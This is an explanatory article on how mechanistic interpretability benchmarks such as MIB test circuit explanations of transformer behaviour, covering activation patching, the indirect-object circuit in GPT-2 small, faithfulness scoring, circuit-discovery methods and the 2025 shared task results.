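# How Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmarks Test Explanations of Model Behaviour

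## What a mechanistic explanation claims and what could make it correct

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a trained neural network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and signals that produce it. For a language model, an explanation might be that certain parts detect a repeated name in a sentence and other parts use that detection to pick the next word. Such explanations are easy to propose but hard to check, because the network learned its procedure through training instead of having it written by a programmer. Benchmarks are fixed collections of tasks, models and scoring rules used to check these explanations and compare the methods that generate them.

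The field does not yet share a formal definition of a "mechanistic description", as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) offers a usable one: a description of internal variables and causal pathways that identifies specific parts, fits them together into a circuit, makes predictions about new examples and can be tested by intervention. It adds the condition that an explanation always concerns one behaviour on one distribution of examples.

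### A transformer as a running sum

The networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts out as an embedding, a learned vector for the token and its position. Each layer of the model then contributes several attention heads, which work in parallel, and after them an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each position separately. Every one of these components computes a vector from the current value of the stream and adds the result back in. After *L* layers the stream at a given position is therefore

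$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{i=0}^{L-1}\Big(\sum_j h_{i,j} + m_i\Big)$$

where $x_0$ is the embedding, $h_{i,j}$ the output of head *j* in layer *i*, and $m_i$ the output of that layer's MLP. Cutting the sum off earlier gives the vector that a component in a middle layer reads. At the end the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The higher the logit, the more probable the token.

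Attention heads are the only components that move information between positions. At each position, a head computes a query from the stream there, and a key and a value from the stream at that position and each earlier one. The match between the query and a position's key sets how much weight that position gets, or how strongly the head "attends" to it. The head then takes the weighted sum of the values, multiplies it by one more matrix, and adds the result to the stream at the query's position. An earlier component can therefore influence a head through the head's queries, keys or values.

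Because the stream is a sum, an experimenter can replace one component's term with another vector, and every later component will compute from the altered total. Nearly every test of a circuit relies on this kind of replacement. The sum also connects each component to every later one, and each connection is called an edge. For GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, *Mechanistic Unveiling of Transformer Circuits* (2025) counts 158 nodes and 32,491 edges. The nodes are 144 heads, 12 MLPs, the input and the output. Counting each head's query, key and value inputs separately gives the total number of edges. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges proposed as the source of a given behaviour.

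Researchers look for features as well as components, because signals in the residual stream have to share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the MLP neurons in earlier layers outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. Features are directions, or other functions of a hidden vector, that might each stand for one concept.

### One patch, step by step

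The most familiar test case is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang et al., 2022) studied how GPT-2 small does this, using sentences generated from 15 templates. It measured performance by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Across 100,000 examples, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

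To find out whether a component contributes, researchers ablate it, meaning they replace its output. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, and they point out that zero is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the usual average as a kind of constant. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of prompts. Wang and colleagues used sentences with three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave an apple to"), so the average retains the information that a name belongs in that position, but not which name it is or that one name occurs twice. Averaging over ordinary IOI sentences would have retained the repetition.

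Resampling ablation replaces a component's value with the value it takes on another prompt, called the counterfactual input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits and variables, bases its evaluations on such replacements because the component then only takes values that it would really take. The choice of counterfactual determines what the test can detect. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give the example of swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of". This swap reveals components that handle the person but misses any that only register that the answer should be a country.

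Copying a signal from one run into another is called activation patching. The following example adapts one of Wang and colleagues' experiments to the apple sentence.

1. The model processes the counterfactual "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", and the experimenter saves the outputs of four heads: 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 (layer first, then head, both counted from zero).
2. The model processes the original sentence, but the experimenter overwrites those four outputs with the saved ones.
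3. All later components compute as usual from the altered stream.
4. The experimenter compares the logit difference with its unpatched value.

On average it went from 3.55 to −3.16. With four of its 144 heads changed, the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary".

However, the counterfactual differs from the original both in which name is repeated and in whether that name comes first or second in the opening clause. Wang and colleagues built more sentences to test these differences separately. Signals from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave an apple to", which changes only the position of the repeated name, brought the logit difference to −0.99. Signals from "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave an apple to", which changes only which name is repeated, brought it to 1.77. The sum of a position effect (2.31) and a smaller name effect (0.99)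 fits all six combinations they tried with a mean error of 7% of the baseline.

Patching can be done in two directions. Here, counterfactual signals were put into an original run, which tests whether the original signals were necessary. Putting original signals into a counterfactual run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give different results. If a component needs both inputs A and B, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, and if either input is enough, damaging A alone does not disrupt it.

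### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits using path patching, a finer version of the technique. It alters a head's signal only along a chosen connection. They identified 26 heads in seven classes, and many later benchmarks use this list as their reference circuit.

| Class | Heads | Position | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after the first "John" | copy information about the preceding token |
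| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | signal that the name occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | same signal, by way of the Previous Token Heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | last token | steer the Name Movers away from "John" |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | last token | attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | last token | push against the name they attend to |
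| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | last token | take over if the Name Movers fail |

In the main pathway, the Previous Token Heads write information about "John" at the position of "went". At the second "John", the Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and the Induction Heads attend to "went". Both of these groups signal in the residual stream that "John" is repeated. The S-Inhibition Heads move that signal to the last token, where it enters the queries of the Name Movers and lowers the attention weight they give to "John". The Name Movers then attend mostly to "Mary", with an average weight of 0.59, and raise its logit.

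This is impressive work, and Wang and colleagues are open about its gaps. They left all MLPs running. Ablating every MLP after the first reduced the logit difference to −1.1, so the 26 heads cannot do the task by themselves. Ablating all three Name Movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. The eight Backup Name Movers are the compensating heads that had an effect above 2% and did not belong to another class. Wang and colleagues call the 2% cut-off arbitrary.

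Single-head patching would also have missed some of the listed heads. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) changed the second "John" in the prompt to "Mary" and patched one head at a time. They detected three of the four S-Inhibition Heads but only one of the three Name Movers.

The circuit is also specific to the kind of sentence it was found on. If an extra sentence mentions Mary again ("Mary had a good day"), GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name 23% of the time. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that the isolated circuit outperforms the full model on variants that repeat the indirect object, and that explaining the full model's behaviour takes 10 more edges for one variant and 20 more for another.

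### Four claims in one explanation

The IOI account includes four different kinds of claim. The first is that the S-Inhibition Heads matter, which the patch above supports well. The second is about connections, that these heads work through the Name Movers' queries. The third is about meaning, that their signal encodes the position of the first "John". The fourth is a higher-level claim about the algorithm: find the names, discard the repeated one, and output what remains.

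Evidence that components matter does not establish how they are connected. If patching head A changes the output and patching head B does too, A may act only through B, or A may act directly while B reads A and boosts its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching whole components gives the same result in both cases, and that only path patching distinguishes them.

It is even harder to establish what a component's activity means. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, distinguish between the information an observer can decode from a vector, the information the network uses, and the role a component plays. One can be sure that a head matters and still be wrong about what it does. For example, an earlier study of IOI in another model, Pythia-160M, described head 2.6 as a previous-token head. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026),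 in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, checked this description on 150 passages of ordinary text and found that the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

Hu and colleagues cite findings that circuit algorithms remained fairly consistent across training and model scale even as different components implemented them. Whether a list of heads is correct therefore does not determine whether the proposed algorithm is correct. Papers tend to blur these distinctions, and *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that words like "circuit" and "mechanism" refer to different quantities in different papers.

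### What could make a claim correct

A benchmark needs some basis for marking a claim right or wrong, and every basis depends on assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that the field rarely states them. None of the ten papers they audited had a dedicated section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, and eight wholly or partly used a validation score in place of those assumptions. The sample was small, hand-picked and coded by one person, so the audit shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. Lin and Liu also seem to judge Wang and colleagues too harshly, since Wang and colleagues tested their own circuit for missing parts and reported that it fails the most demanding version of the test.

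The most common ground for calling a circuit correct is that the output survives ablation. The experimenter keeps the proposed circuit, replaces the signals of everything outside it, and measures how closely the output matches the full model's, which is called faithfulness. Wang and colleagues' circuit kept 87% of the logit difference. Inferring a correct circuit from a good match requires three assumptions: the replacement signals remove what the task needs without upsetting the circuit itself, the output measure captures the behaviour, and the model has no second route to the same output. Wang and colleagues illustrate the last assumption with an imagined model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one, so either alone would pass. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) raises the further problem that the test runs the circuit in an altered environment, where the score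 can favour a circuit that reproduces the intact model less well than another does. At best, faithfulness supports claims about parts and edges but gives no evidence about what the signals mean.

A more demanding standard for correctness is that an intervention has the effect the explanation predicts. In one track of Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, a claim succeeds if changing a variable in the proposed algorithm and changing the matching part of the network alter the output in the same way. Wang and colleagues tested whether a position signal encodes absolute or relative position by patching in S-Inhibition outputs from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two "Johns". The logit difference barely changed (3.56 before, 3.57 after), which counts against absolute position and fits relative position.

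This reasoning assumes that rival explanations predict a different result, and that the patched vector carries the named variable and nothing else of consequence. Lin and Liu describe a case from Makelov and colleagues in which patching the apparently correct direction produced the expected change, but so did activating an orthogonal direction. An intervention can also give a misleading result by disrupting the rest of the network. Hu and colleagues draw a comparison with the zebra finch, in which suddenly silencing one brain region stops the song at once because it disrupts circuits downstream, while permanently destroying the same region causes only a temporary deficit.

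Both problems are smaller when the answer is known because someone built the model that way. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to implement a specified IOI circuit, so they could score a method by how well it ranks the true edges above the others. This approach relies on the assumptions that training installed the intended circuit and no other route, and that a method that works on a purpose-built model also works on an ordinary one. Careful construction can help with the first assumption but cannot guarantee the second.

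The remaining ground for calling an explanation correct is agreement with earlier researchers. *IBCircuit* (2026) tests a discovery method partly by whether it reproduces published circuits, including IOI. *MechRL* (2026), which trains agents to find circuits, calls this "ground-truth recovery". It argues that because people found the published circuits without using the method's reward, "recovering them shows the circuit captures the real mechanism". That conclusion is too strong, because the researchers did use patching, and methods that both rely on patching can miss the same things. Treating agreement as evidence of correctness also assumes that the published circuit is complete and correctly described. For IOI, that would mean treating an arbitrary 2% cut-off as a fact about GPT-2.

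It also assumes that the new result is independent of the old one, which can't be taken for granted now that language models do some of the research. Haklay and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.1 run experiments on the components of six published circuits and describe what each one does, with GPT-5 judging whether the descriptions matched the published ones. The results looked competitive. Then they asked Claude about the IOI circuit without any experiments, and it listed the classes of heads with their layer and head numbers. GPT-5 showed signs of recalling the circuit too. Claude was not relying on memory alone, since accuracy fell sharply when they scrambled most of the experimental results. But accuracy hardly dropped under milder scrambling, and they could not tell whether Claude was interpreting the results correctly despite the noise or remembering the paper.

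## Scoring a circuit by removing everything else

Wang and colleagues judged their IOI circuit on faithfulness, completeness and minimality. All three criteria use $F(X)$, the average logit difference when the experimenter keeps a set of components $X$ and ablates everything else. A circuit $C$ is faithful to the full model $M$ if $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small. For IOI, this gap was about 0.46, and the circuit kept 87% of the logit difference.

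A faithful circuit can still lack parts that the model uses. Suppose a researcher had found the Name Movers but not the Backup Name Movers. The backups matter mostly when the Name Movers fail, so the smaller circuit could still score well on ordinary prompts. The completeness test damages the circuit and the model in the same way and compares them again. In the definition that *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* quotes from Wang and colleagues, the incompleteness score

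$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should be small for every subset $K$ of the circuit. Let $K$ be the three Name Movers. The full model then loses only 5% of its logit difference, while a circuit without backups has almost nothing left to raise "Mary", so its incompleteness score is large. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways: at random, one class of heads at a time, and by a greedy search for the largest gap. Their circuit failed on the subsets from the greedy search.

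Minimality tests whether a circuit contains unnecessary components. The test is needed because the full model would pass the other two trivially. A component $v$ passes if, for some subset $K$, removing $v$ as well as $K$ has a much different effect from removing $K$ alone, so that $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large. The test also removes $K$ because a backup head may do almost nothing until the Name Movers are removed.

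*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi et al., 2024) turned similar criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. The circuits hard-coded into a model met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

### The circuit track of MIB

These criteria suit a single, closely studied circuit. Mueller and colleagues wanted to compare automatic circuit-finding methods, so the circuit track of their benchmark, MIB, scores each method on the series of circuits it produces, from very small to very large.

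The track has four tasks: IOI; addition and subtraction of numbers with up to two digits; multiple-choice questions about colours whose answer is in the prompt ("A box is brown. What color is a box?"); and ARC, a set of grade-school science questions split into Easy and Challenge parts. The four ordinary models are GPT-2 small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues kept only the eleven model-task pairs in which the model does the task well, so GPT-2 small appears only on IOI. They also trained a fifth model with a known circuit.

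Each task has public training, validation and test examples, plus a private test set. For IOI, the private set has 1,000 sentences with names and objects that do not occur in the public data. There are far fewer colour questions, with 110 for training and 50 in each test set. Entrants upload either nine circuits of prescribed sizes or an importance score for every edge, and the organisers run the private test.

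Every example comes with a fixed counterfactual input, so all methods are tested with the same replacement signals and their scores are comparable. On IOI, however, these scores can miss omitted components, because the circuit track's counterfactual changes only the second mention of the repeated name. If the original opens with Nick and John and ends in "Nick offered a nail to", the counterfactual has the same opening and ends in "Bob offered a nail to". A transformer's components at one position receive no information from later positions, so every signal before the changed name is the same in both runs, and swapping it changes nothing. The Previous Token Heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit act at one of those earlier positions, right after the first mention of the repeated name. A circuit can omit them there without losing any faithfulness on MIB, so a perfect score would not show that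 the circuit is complete.

Mueller and colleagues define faithfulness as a ratio:

$$f(C, N) = \frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(N) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Here $N$ is the full network, $\emptyset$ is the network with every component ablated, and $m$ is the logit difference between the correct answers to the original and the counterfactual prompt. For "The sum of 27 and 64 is:", with the counterfactual "The sum of 42 and 29 is:", $m$ compares the logits of 91 and 71. A circuit with $f = 0$ has the same logit difference as the fully ablated network, and one with $f = 1$ has the same logit difference as the full network. $f$ can also go above 1, when the circuit's logit difference is larger than the full network's, or below 0, when it is smaller than the fully ablated network's.

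MIB has no automatic completeness score for the four ordinary models. Mueller and colleagues considered measuring the faithfulness of everything outside the circuit, which should be low if the circuit is complete. They decided against it because removing only part of a circuit often ruins performance, so a low value would not show that the circuit is complete. The model with the known circuit allows a partial test of completeness.

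### Two areas under one curve

Many discovery methods rank edges and keep those above a threshold. To stop the choice of threshold from deciding the comparison, Mueller and colleagues evaluate $f$ at many sizes. Let $C_k$ be a circuit with at most a share $k$ of the model's edges. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and the integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\,dk$$

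A high CPR means that the method finds components that help the model do the task. A CMD near 0 means that the method's circuits behave like the full model, including any parts that work against the right answer. Earlier papers used "faithfulness" for both ideas and often selected components for one but scored them for the other. MIB also separates the two when selecting components, taking the edges with the highest signed scores for CPR and the edges with the largest absolute scores for CMD.

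On the private IOI test, edge activation patching found circuits that perform the task well but poorly describe how GPT-2 does it. The method, which ablates each edge in turn and records the effect, reached a CPR of 2.39. The full model has an $f$ of 1, so the partial circuits must have averaged nearly 3. Ranking edges by signed score probably left out those from components like the Negative Name Movers, which reduce the model's preference for the correct name.

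*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) scores a newer method with both measures, but objects that CMD penalises a method for correctly identifying harmful components, because including them in the circuit lowers $f$. The paper therefore reports its CMD results in an appendix. The objection is only partly right. The full model also contains the harmful components, so a circuit with the right mix of helpful and harmful components should land near $f = 1$. The CMD worsens when harmful components rank well above the helpful ones they offset, and a small circuit built from such a ranking does misrepresent the model.

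### How much small circuits count

Mueller and colleagues approximate the integrals from ten circuit sizes with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points with straight lines and adds up the areas underneath. The result is a weighted sum in which each size's weight is half the distance between its two neighbours. The weights below follow from their grid and are listed with the edge counts for GPT-2 small.

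| Share of edges kept | Edges in GPT-2 small | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 32 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2% | 64 | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 162 | 0.004 |
| 1% | 324 | 0.0075 |
| 2% | 649 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 1,624 | 0.04 |
| 10% | 3,249 | 0.075 |
| 20% | 6,498 | 0.2 |
| 50% | 16,245 | 0.4 |
| 100% | 32,491 | 0.25 |

If a method's circuits recover nothing until they contain the whole model, then $f = 0$ at every circuit size up to half the edges and $f = 1$ with all of them. The method's CMD is the sum of the first nine weights, or about 0.75, and its CPR is 0.25. MIB's random baseline gets the same scores on GPT-2, which suggests that even 16,245 randomly chosen edges recover almost nothing on average.

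A method that reaches $f = 1$ at 1% of the edges and stays there has a CMD of 0.0005 + 0.002 + 0.004, or about 0.007. One that reaches $f = 1$ only at 5% has a CMD of about 0.034. In GPT-2, the first circuit has 324 edges, which a patient researcher might work through, and the second has 1,624, yet the scores differ by less than 0.03. A method with $f = 1$ at every size except half the edges, where $f$ is 0.9, scores 0.04 and so ranks below both.

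Circuits small enough to serve as explanations have almost no influence on the score. All circuits with up to 1% of the model's edges together carry 1.4% of the weight, while the circuit with half the edges carries 40%. MIB's tables round to two decimals, so a method that finds a perfect circuit of 32 edges and one that finds nothing below 324 edges could differ by only 0.01. Measuring size on a logarithmic scale would give the nine intervals between tested sizes roughly equal weight, which would better suit a test of explanations.

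### How the methods choose edges

No one can test every subset of a model's edges. Discovery methods differ mainly in the shortcut they take.

**ACDC** (automatic circuit discovery), which Conmy and colleagues published in 2023, prunes the model edge by edge:

1. Begin with every edge in place.
2. Working back from the output, replace one edge's signal with its counterfactual value.
3. If the output moves by less than a set tolerance, leave the edge ablated for good. Otherwise restore it.
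4. Continue to the input. The surviving edges are the circuit.

ACDC needs at least one run of the model per edge. Each decision also depends on which edges it has already removed, so testing them in a different order can give a different circuit. MIB's published results do not include ACDC. The most similar method they include is edge activation patching, which needs about as much compute but restores each edge before testing the next. Mueller and colleagues could run this method only on GPT-2 and Qwen.

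**Edge attribution patching** (EAP) estimates all of those effects at once. For an edge from component $u$ to component $v$, let $a_u$ and $a'_u$ be the output of $u$ on the original and the counterfactual prompt, and $a_v$ the input of $v$. The score is

$$(a_u - a'_u) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_v}$$

with the gradient taken on the original prompt. The difference says how far the signal would move, and the gradient says how steeply the logit difference responds to a small movement at $v$. One forward pass on each prompt and one backward pass supply the numbers for every edge.

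The estimate assumes a constant slope between the original and counterfactual values, but the slope often changes. For example, a signal might be 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, while the logit difference rises one-for-one with the signal up to 1 and then stays flat. Replacing the signal lowers the logit difference by 1, but the slope at the original value is 0, so EAP gives the edge a score of 0 and discards it. Attention can saturate in this way, because once a head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a slightly better match with that token changes little.

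**EAP with integrated gradients** (EAP-IG) averages the slope over several points between the two values. With five steps in the same example, the signal takes the values 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2. The slope is 1 at the first two and 0 at the other three, so the average is 0.4. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives 0.8, much closer to the true effect. MIB includes two versions, both with five steps. EAP-IG-inputs blends only the embeddings of the two prompts and lets the network calculate the rest, so the compute needed grows with the number of steps. EAP-IG-activations blends the signals inside the network one layer at a time, which multiplies that compute by the number of layers (12 for GPT-2 small).

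**Edge pruning** learns which edges to keep, and belongs to a family of methods that train a mask:

1. Give every edge a number between 0 and 1.
2. Run the model with each edge's signal partly replaced, more so the lower its number.
3. Adjust the numbers by gradient descent to keep the output close to the full model's, with a penalty for every edge that stays in.
4. After training, keep the edges with high numbers.

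Because the edges change together, a mask can pick up combinations that one-at-a-time methods miss, but it requires a training run for each task and model. MIB's own example of this family is uniform gradient sampling (UGS), which draws each edge's number at random during training from a distribution it learns. UGS needed too much memory for the larger models.

Other methods in MIB score whole components instead of edges. To compare the two kinds of method, Mueller and colleagues count a component as all of its outgoing edges. A head in GPT-2's first layer has 409 outgoing edges, 1.3% of the model's total, so including one would exceed the limit for the four smallest circuits. The researchers therefore let these methods select individual dimensions of a component's output, each of which counts as a fraction of the component's edges.

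*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, July 2026) introduces CircuitKIT, a library of thirteen discovery algorithms that share one output format, so researchers can try several methods on their own task without combining separate codebases. Six of the algorithms, including ACDC, EAP and EAP-IG, have been tested across the GPT-2, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, and the other seven only on IOI in GPT-2. Seth and colleagues recommend EAP-IG as the default. The library also offers methods that need no counterfactual prompts, which are often the hardest thing to write for a new task.

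### What MIB found

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG-inputs does best on average by both measures. Its gain over plain EAP depends on the model. On the public IOI test, the two methods had the same CMD on GPT-2 (0.03), but on Qwen, EAP scored 0.15 and EAP-IG-inputs scored 0.02.

The source of the replacement signals mattered even more. On GPT-2, EAP scored 0.03 with counterfactual signals, 0.29 with averages and 0.30 with "optimal" values, which are fixed vectors that Mueller and colleagues trained to do as little damage as possible. They expected this result because the evaluation also uses counterfactual signals. The result shows that a method does better when its ablations match the test's, but it is weak evidence of which kind of ablation finds the more accurate circuit.

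Edge activation patching, which measures the effects that EAP only estimates, gave the most surprising result. It had the best CMD of all on GPT-2 (0.02) but scored 0.49 on Qwen, far worse than the estimation methods. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran this slow method on too few examples, or that effects measured one edge at a time do not predict what happens when thousands of edges are removed at once. The second explanation would also apply to EAP and EAP-IG, which did well, so the shortage of examples looks like the larger cause.

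Methods that score components instead of edges did poorly on CMD. But on the colour questions, component scoring with integrated gradients had the highest CPR of any method for both Gemma (1.71) and Llama (1.87), compared with 1.64 and 1.05 for EAP-IG-inputs. These results, from Mueller and colleagues' own CPR table, don't fully support their claim that component-scoring methods underperform on both measures.

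Some scores also differed greatly between the two test sets. For Llama on the ARC Challenge questions, EAP-IG-inputs had a CPR of 0.98 on the public test set but 0.31 on the private one, close to the random baseline's 0.25. Its CMD was 0.22 on both. So a CPR from a single test set is weak evidence about a method, at least on the harder tasks.

### The 2025 shared task

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on interpreting language models, opened MIB to outside entrants in 2025. Three teams submitted a total of eight methods to the circuit track (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*).

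Mondorf, Wang and colleagues combined existing methods in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*. Their parallel ensemble averages each edge's scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG, which worked better than taking the minimum, maximum or a weighted average. The sequential ensemble starts edge pruning from the EAP-IG-inputs scores so that training converges faster. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores.

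Another team kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how to build a circuit from them. An edge can help on some examples and hurt on others, so the team recomputed the scores on many resamples of the training data and kept only the edges whose scores always had the same sign. To control the balance between helpful and harmful edges, they reserved a fixed share of the circuit for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest with those whose scores had the largest absolute values. Finally, they chose the edges by integer linear programming, which optimises the selection as a whole.

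The third team scored complete paths from the input embeddings to the output logits. Ablating an edge disturbs every path that runs through it, but their method, isolating path effects (IPE), changes the messages along only one path.

According to BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* page, entries would be evaluated on MIB's private test set, and Arad and colleagues label their results as private-test scores. However, the baseline scores they print beside the entries match Mueller and colleagues' public-test results. The table below instead compares the entries with the private-test baselines, for IOI on the two models that all three teams attempted.

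| Method | GPT-2 CMD | GPT-2 CPR | Qwen CMD | Qwen CPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| Edge activation patching | 0.01 | 2.39 | 0.48 | 1.20 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 1.26 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | 0.03 | 1.89 | 0.02 | 1.73 |
| EAP-IG-activations | 0.02 | 1.84 | 0.01 | 1.61 |
| UGS | 0.04 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Parallel ensemble | 0.02 | 2.11 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Sequential ensemble | 0.03 | 2.37 | 0.02 | 1.71 |
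| Hybrid ensemble | 0.03 | 2.43 | 0.02 | 1.88 |
| Sign-consistent edges | 0.02 | 1.89 | 0.01 | 1.71 |
| Path scoring (IPE) | 0.02 | 2.24 | 0.57 | 0.35 |

Most methods have a CMD between 0.01 and 0.04 on these two models, which leaves little room for improvement. A small error in the half-size circuit can by itself move a score across that range. No entry beat edge activation patching on GPT-2.

The CPR column gives more support to Arad and colleagues' view that ensembling is promising. The hybrid has the highest value on GPT-2, slightly ahead of edge activation patching, and ties for the highest on Qwen. With the private baselines, the sign-consistent method no longer shows a gain over EAP-IG-inputs on GPT-2, where the two tie, or on Qwen, where EAP-IG-inputs is marginally ahead. It still leads on Llama, with a CPR of 2.39 against 2.04.

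Neither of the other two approaches was reliable across models and tasks. Path scoring did well on GPT-2 but came close to the random baseline on Qwen. For Llama on the colour questions, the sign-consistent method had a CMD of 0.45, worse than the 0.14 for EAP-IG-inputs.

Arad and colleagues say there is no clear winner and the best method depends on the measure. The results are also incomplete, since Mondorf and colleagues submitted them for only three of the eleven combinations of task and model, and the sign-consistent team for nine. The organisers did not compare running times, so the tables do not show whether an ensemble that includes a full round of edge pruning is worth the extra running time over EAP-IG alone.

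## How a worse circuit can get a better faithfulness score

The IOI circuit's score of 87% depends both on the circuit and on how Wang and colleagues tested it. They ablated whole heads, replaced the heads' signals with averages, and kept each head only at the token positions where they had given it a role. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied these choices and rescored the same circuit.

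The IOI explanation is partly about connections, so ablating edges tests it more directly than ablating heads. With edge ablation, the median score rose to well over 100%, so the isolated circuit separated the two names more sharply than GPT-2 does. Replacing ablated signals with resampled ones gave lower scores than replacing them with averages, though the difference was significant only for heads. Ablating at every token position, instead of only those the circuit specifies, also lowered the score.

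Even the order of the arithmetic affected the score. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's, as Wang and colleagues did, gives 89%. Averaging the two prompts' ratios (75% and 200%) gives 138%. On the real prompts, the second calculation also gave much higher percentages than the first.

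The average also hid large differences between prompts. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. A circuit that scores well above 100% on some prompts and well below on others can average close to 100% without matching the model on any of them.

### The ablation is part of the task

These shifts are more than noise, because the replacement signals partly determine what the circuit has to do. Miller and colleagues give the example of a circuit in Pythia 2.8B that recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Accuracy was about 33% when the whole model was mean-ablated, the same as guessing among three sports, but 0% with resampling. The counterfactual prompt always named a player of a different sport, so its signals led the model to answer with that sport.

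Another example comes from a tiny transformer that researchers compiled from a program, so they knew exactly what it computes. One of its edges carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt, so resampling leaves this information intact and a circuit can omit the edge. Zero ablation destroys the information, so the circuit must include the edge. Conmy and colleagues tested three discovery methods that used or approximated resampling, but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues scored edge-based versions of the methods against the resampling circuit, all three recovered it perfectly.

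Miller and colleagues conclude that the best circuit for a set of prompts is defined only once the ablation and the metric are specified. They compared seven earlier circuit papers and found that no two had made all the same choices. A benchmark can deal with this by giving every method the same test, as Mueller and colleagues did with MIB, but the test is useful only if it ranks better circuits above worse ones.

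### Ranking circuits of equal size

*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, which Geng and colleagues released in October 2026, examines whether faithfulness does this. They took a published circuit, removed between one part and 75% of its parts at random, and added the same number from outside it, so the altered circuits were the same size as the original. For IOI this produced 180 circuits, or 16,110 pairs to compare.

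They repeated this for three other circuits that researchers had found by hand:

- Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year.
- Docstring, in which a four-layer model predicts the next argument name in a Python function's documentation.
- Acronym, in which GPT-2 small predicts the letters of an acronym.

They also used ten circuits from InterpBench, a collection of small models trained to contain a specified circuit.

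Each circuit received two measurements. The faithfulness score $F$ was the negative KL divergence on 100 prompts. KL divergence measures how far the circuit's output probabilities are from the full model's, and is zero when they match. The yardstick $Q$ was the share of 100 other prompts on which the circuit's top answer matched the full model's. For Greater-Than, $Q$ was instead the share of completions with a valid later year. If $B$ is the circuit with the better $Q$ and $W$ the one with the worse, faithfulness misranks the pair when

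$$Q(B) > Q(W) \quad\text{and}\quad F(W) > F(B).$$

With resampling, faithfulness misranked between 4.4% and 7.8% of the pairs of altered circuits on the four tasks with human-found circuits, and between 0.7% and 16.3% on InterpBench. Geng and colleagues then changed the ablation used for $F$ but not for $Q$. On Greater-Than, misranking rose from 4.4% under resampling to 53.4% under zero ablation, close to the 50% expected by chance. The table below pools the four tasks with human-found circuits, with percentages calculated from the published counts.

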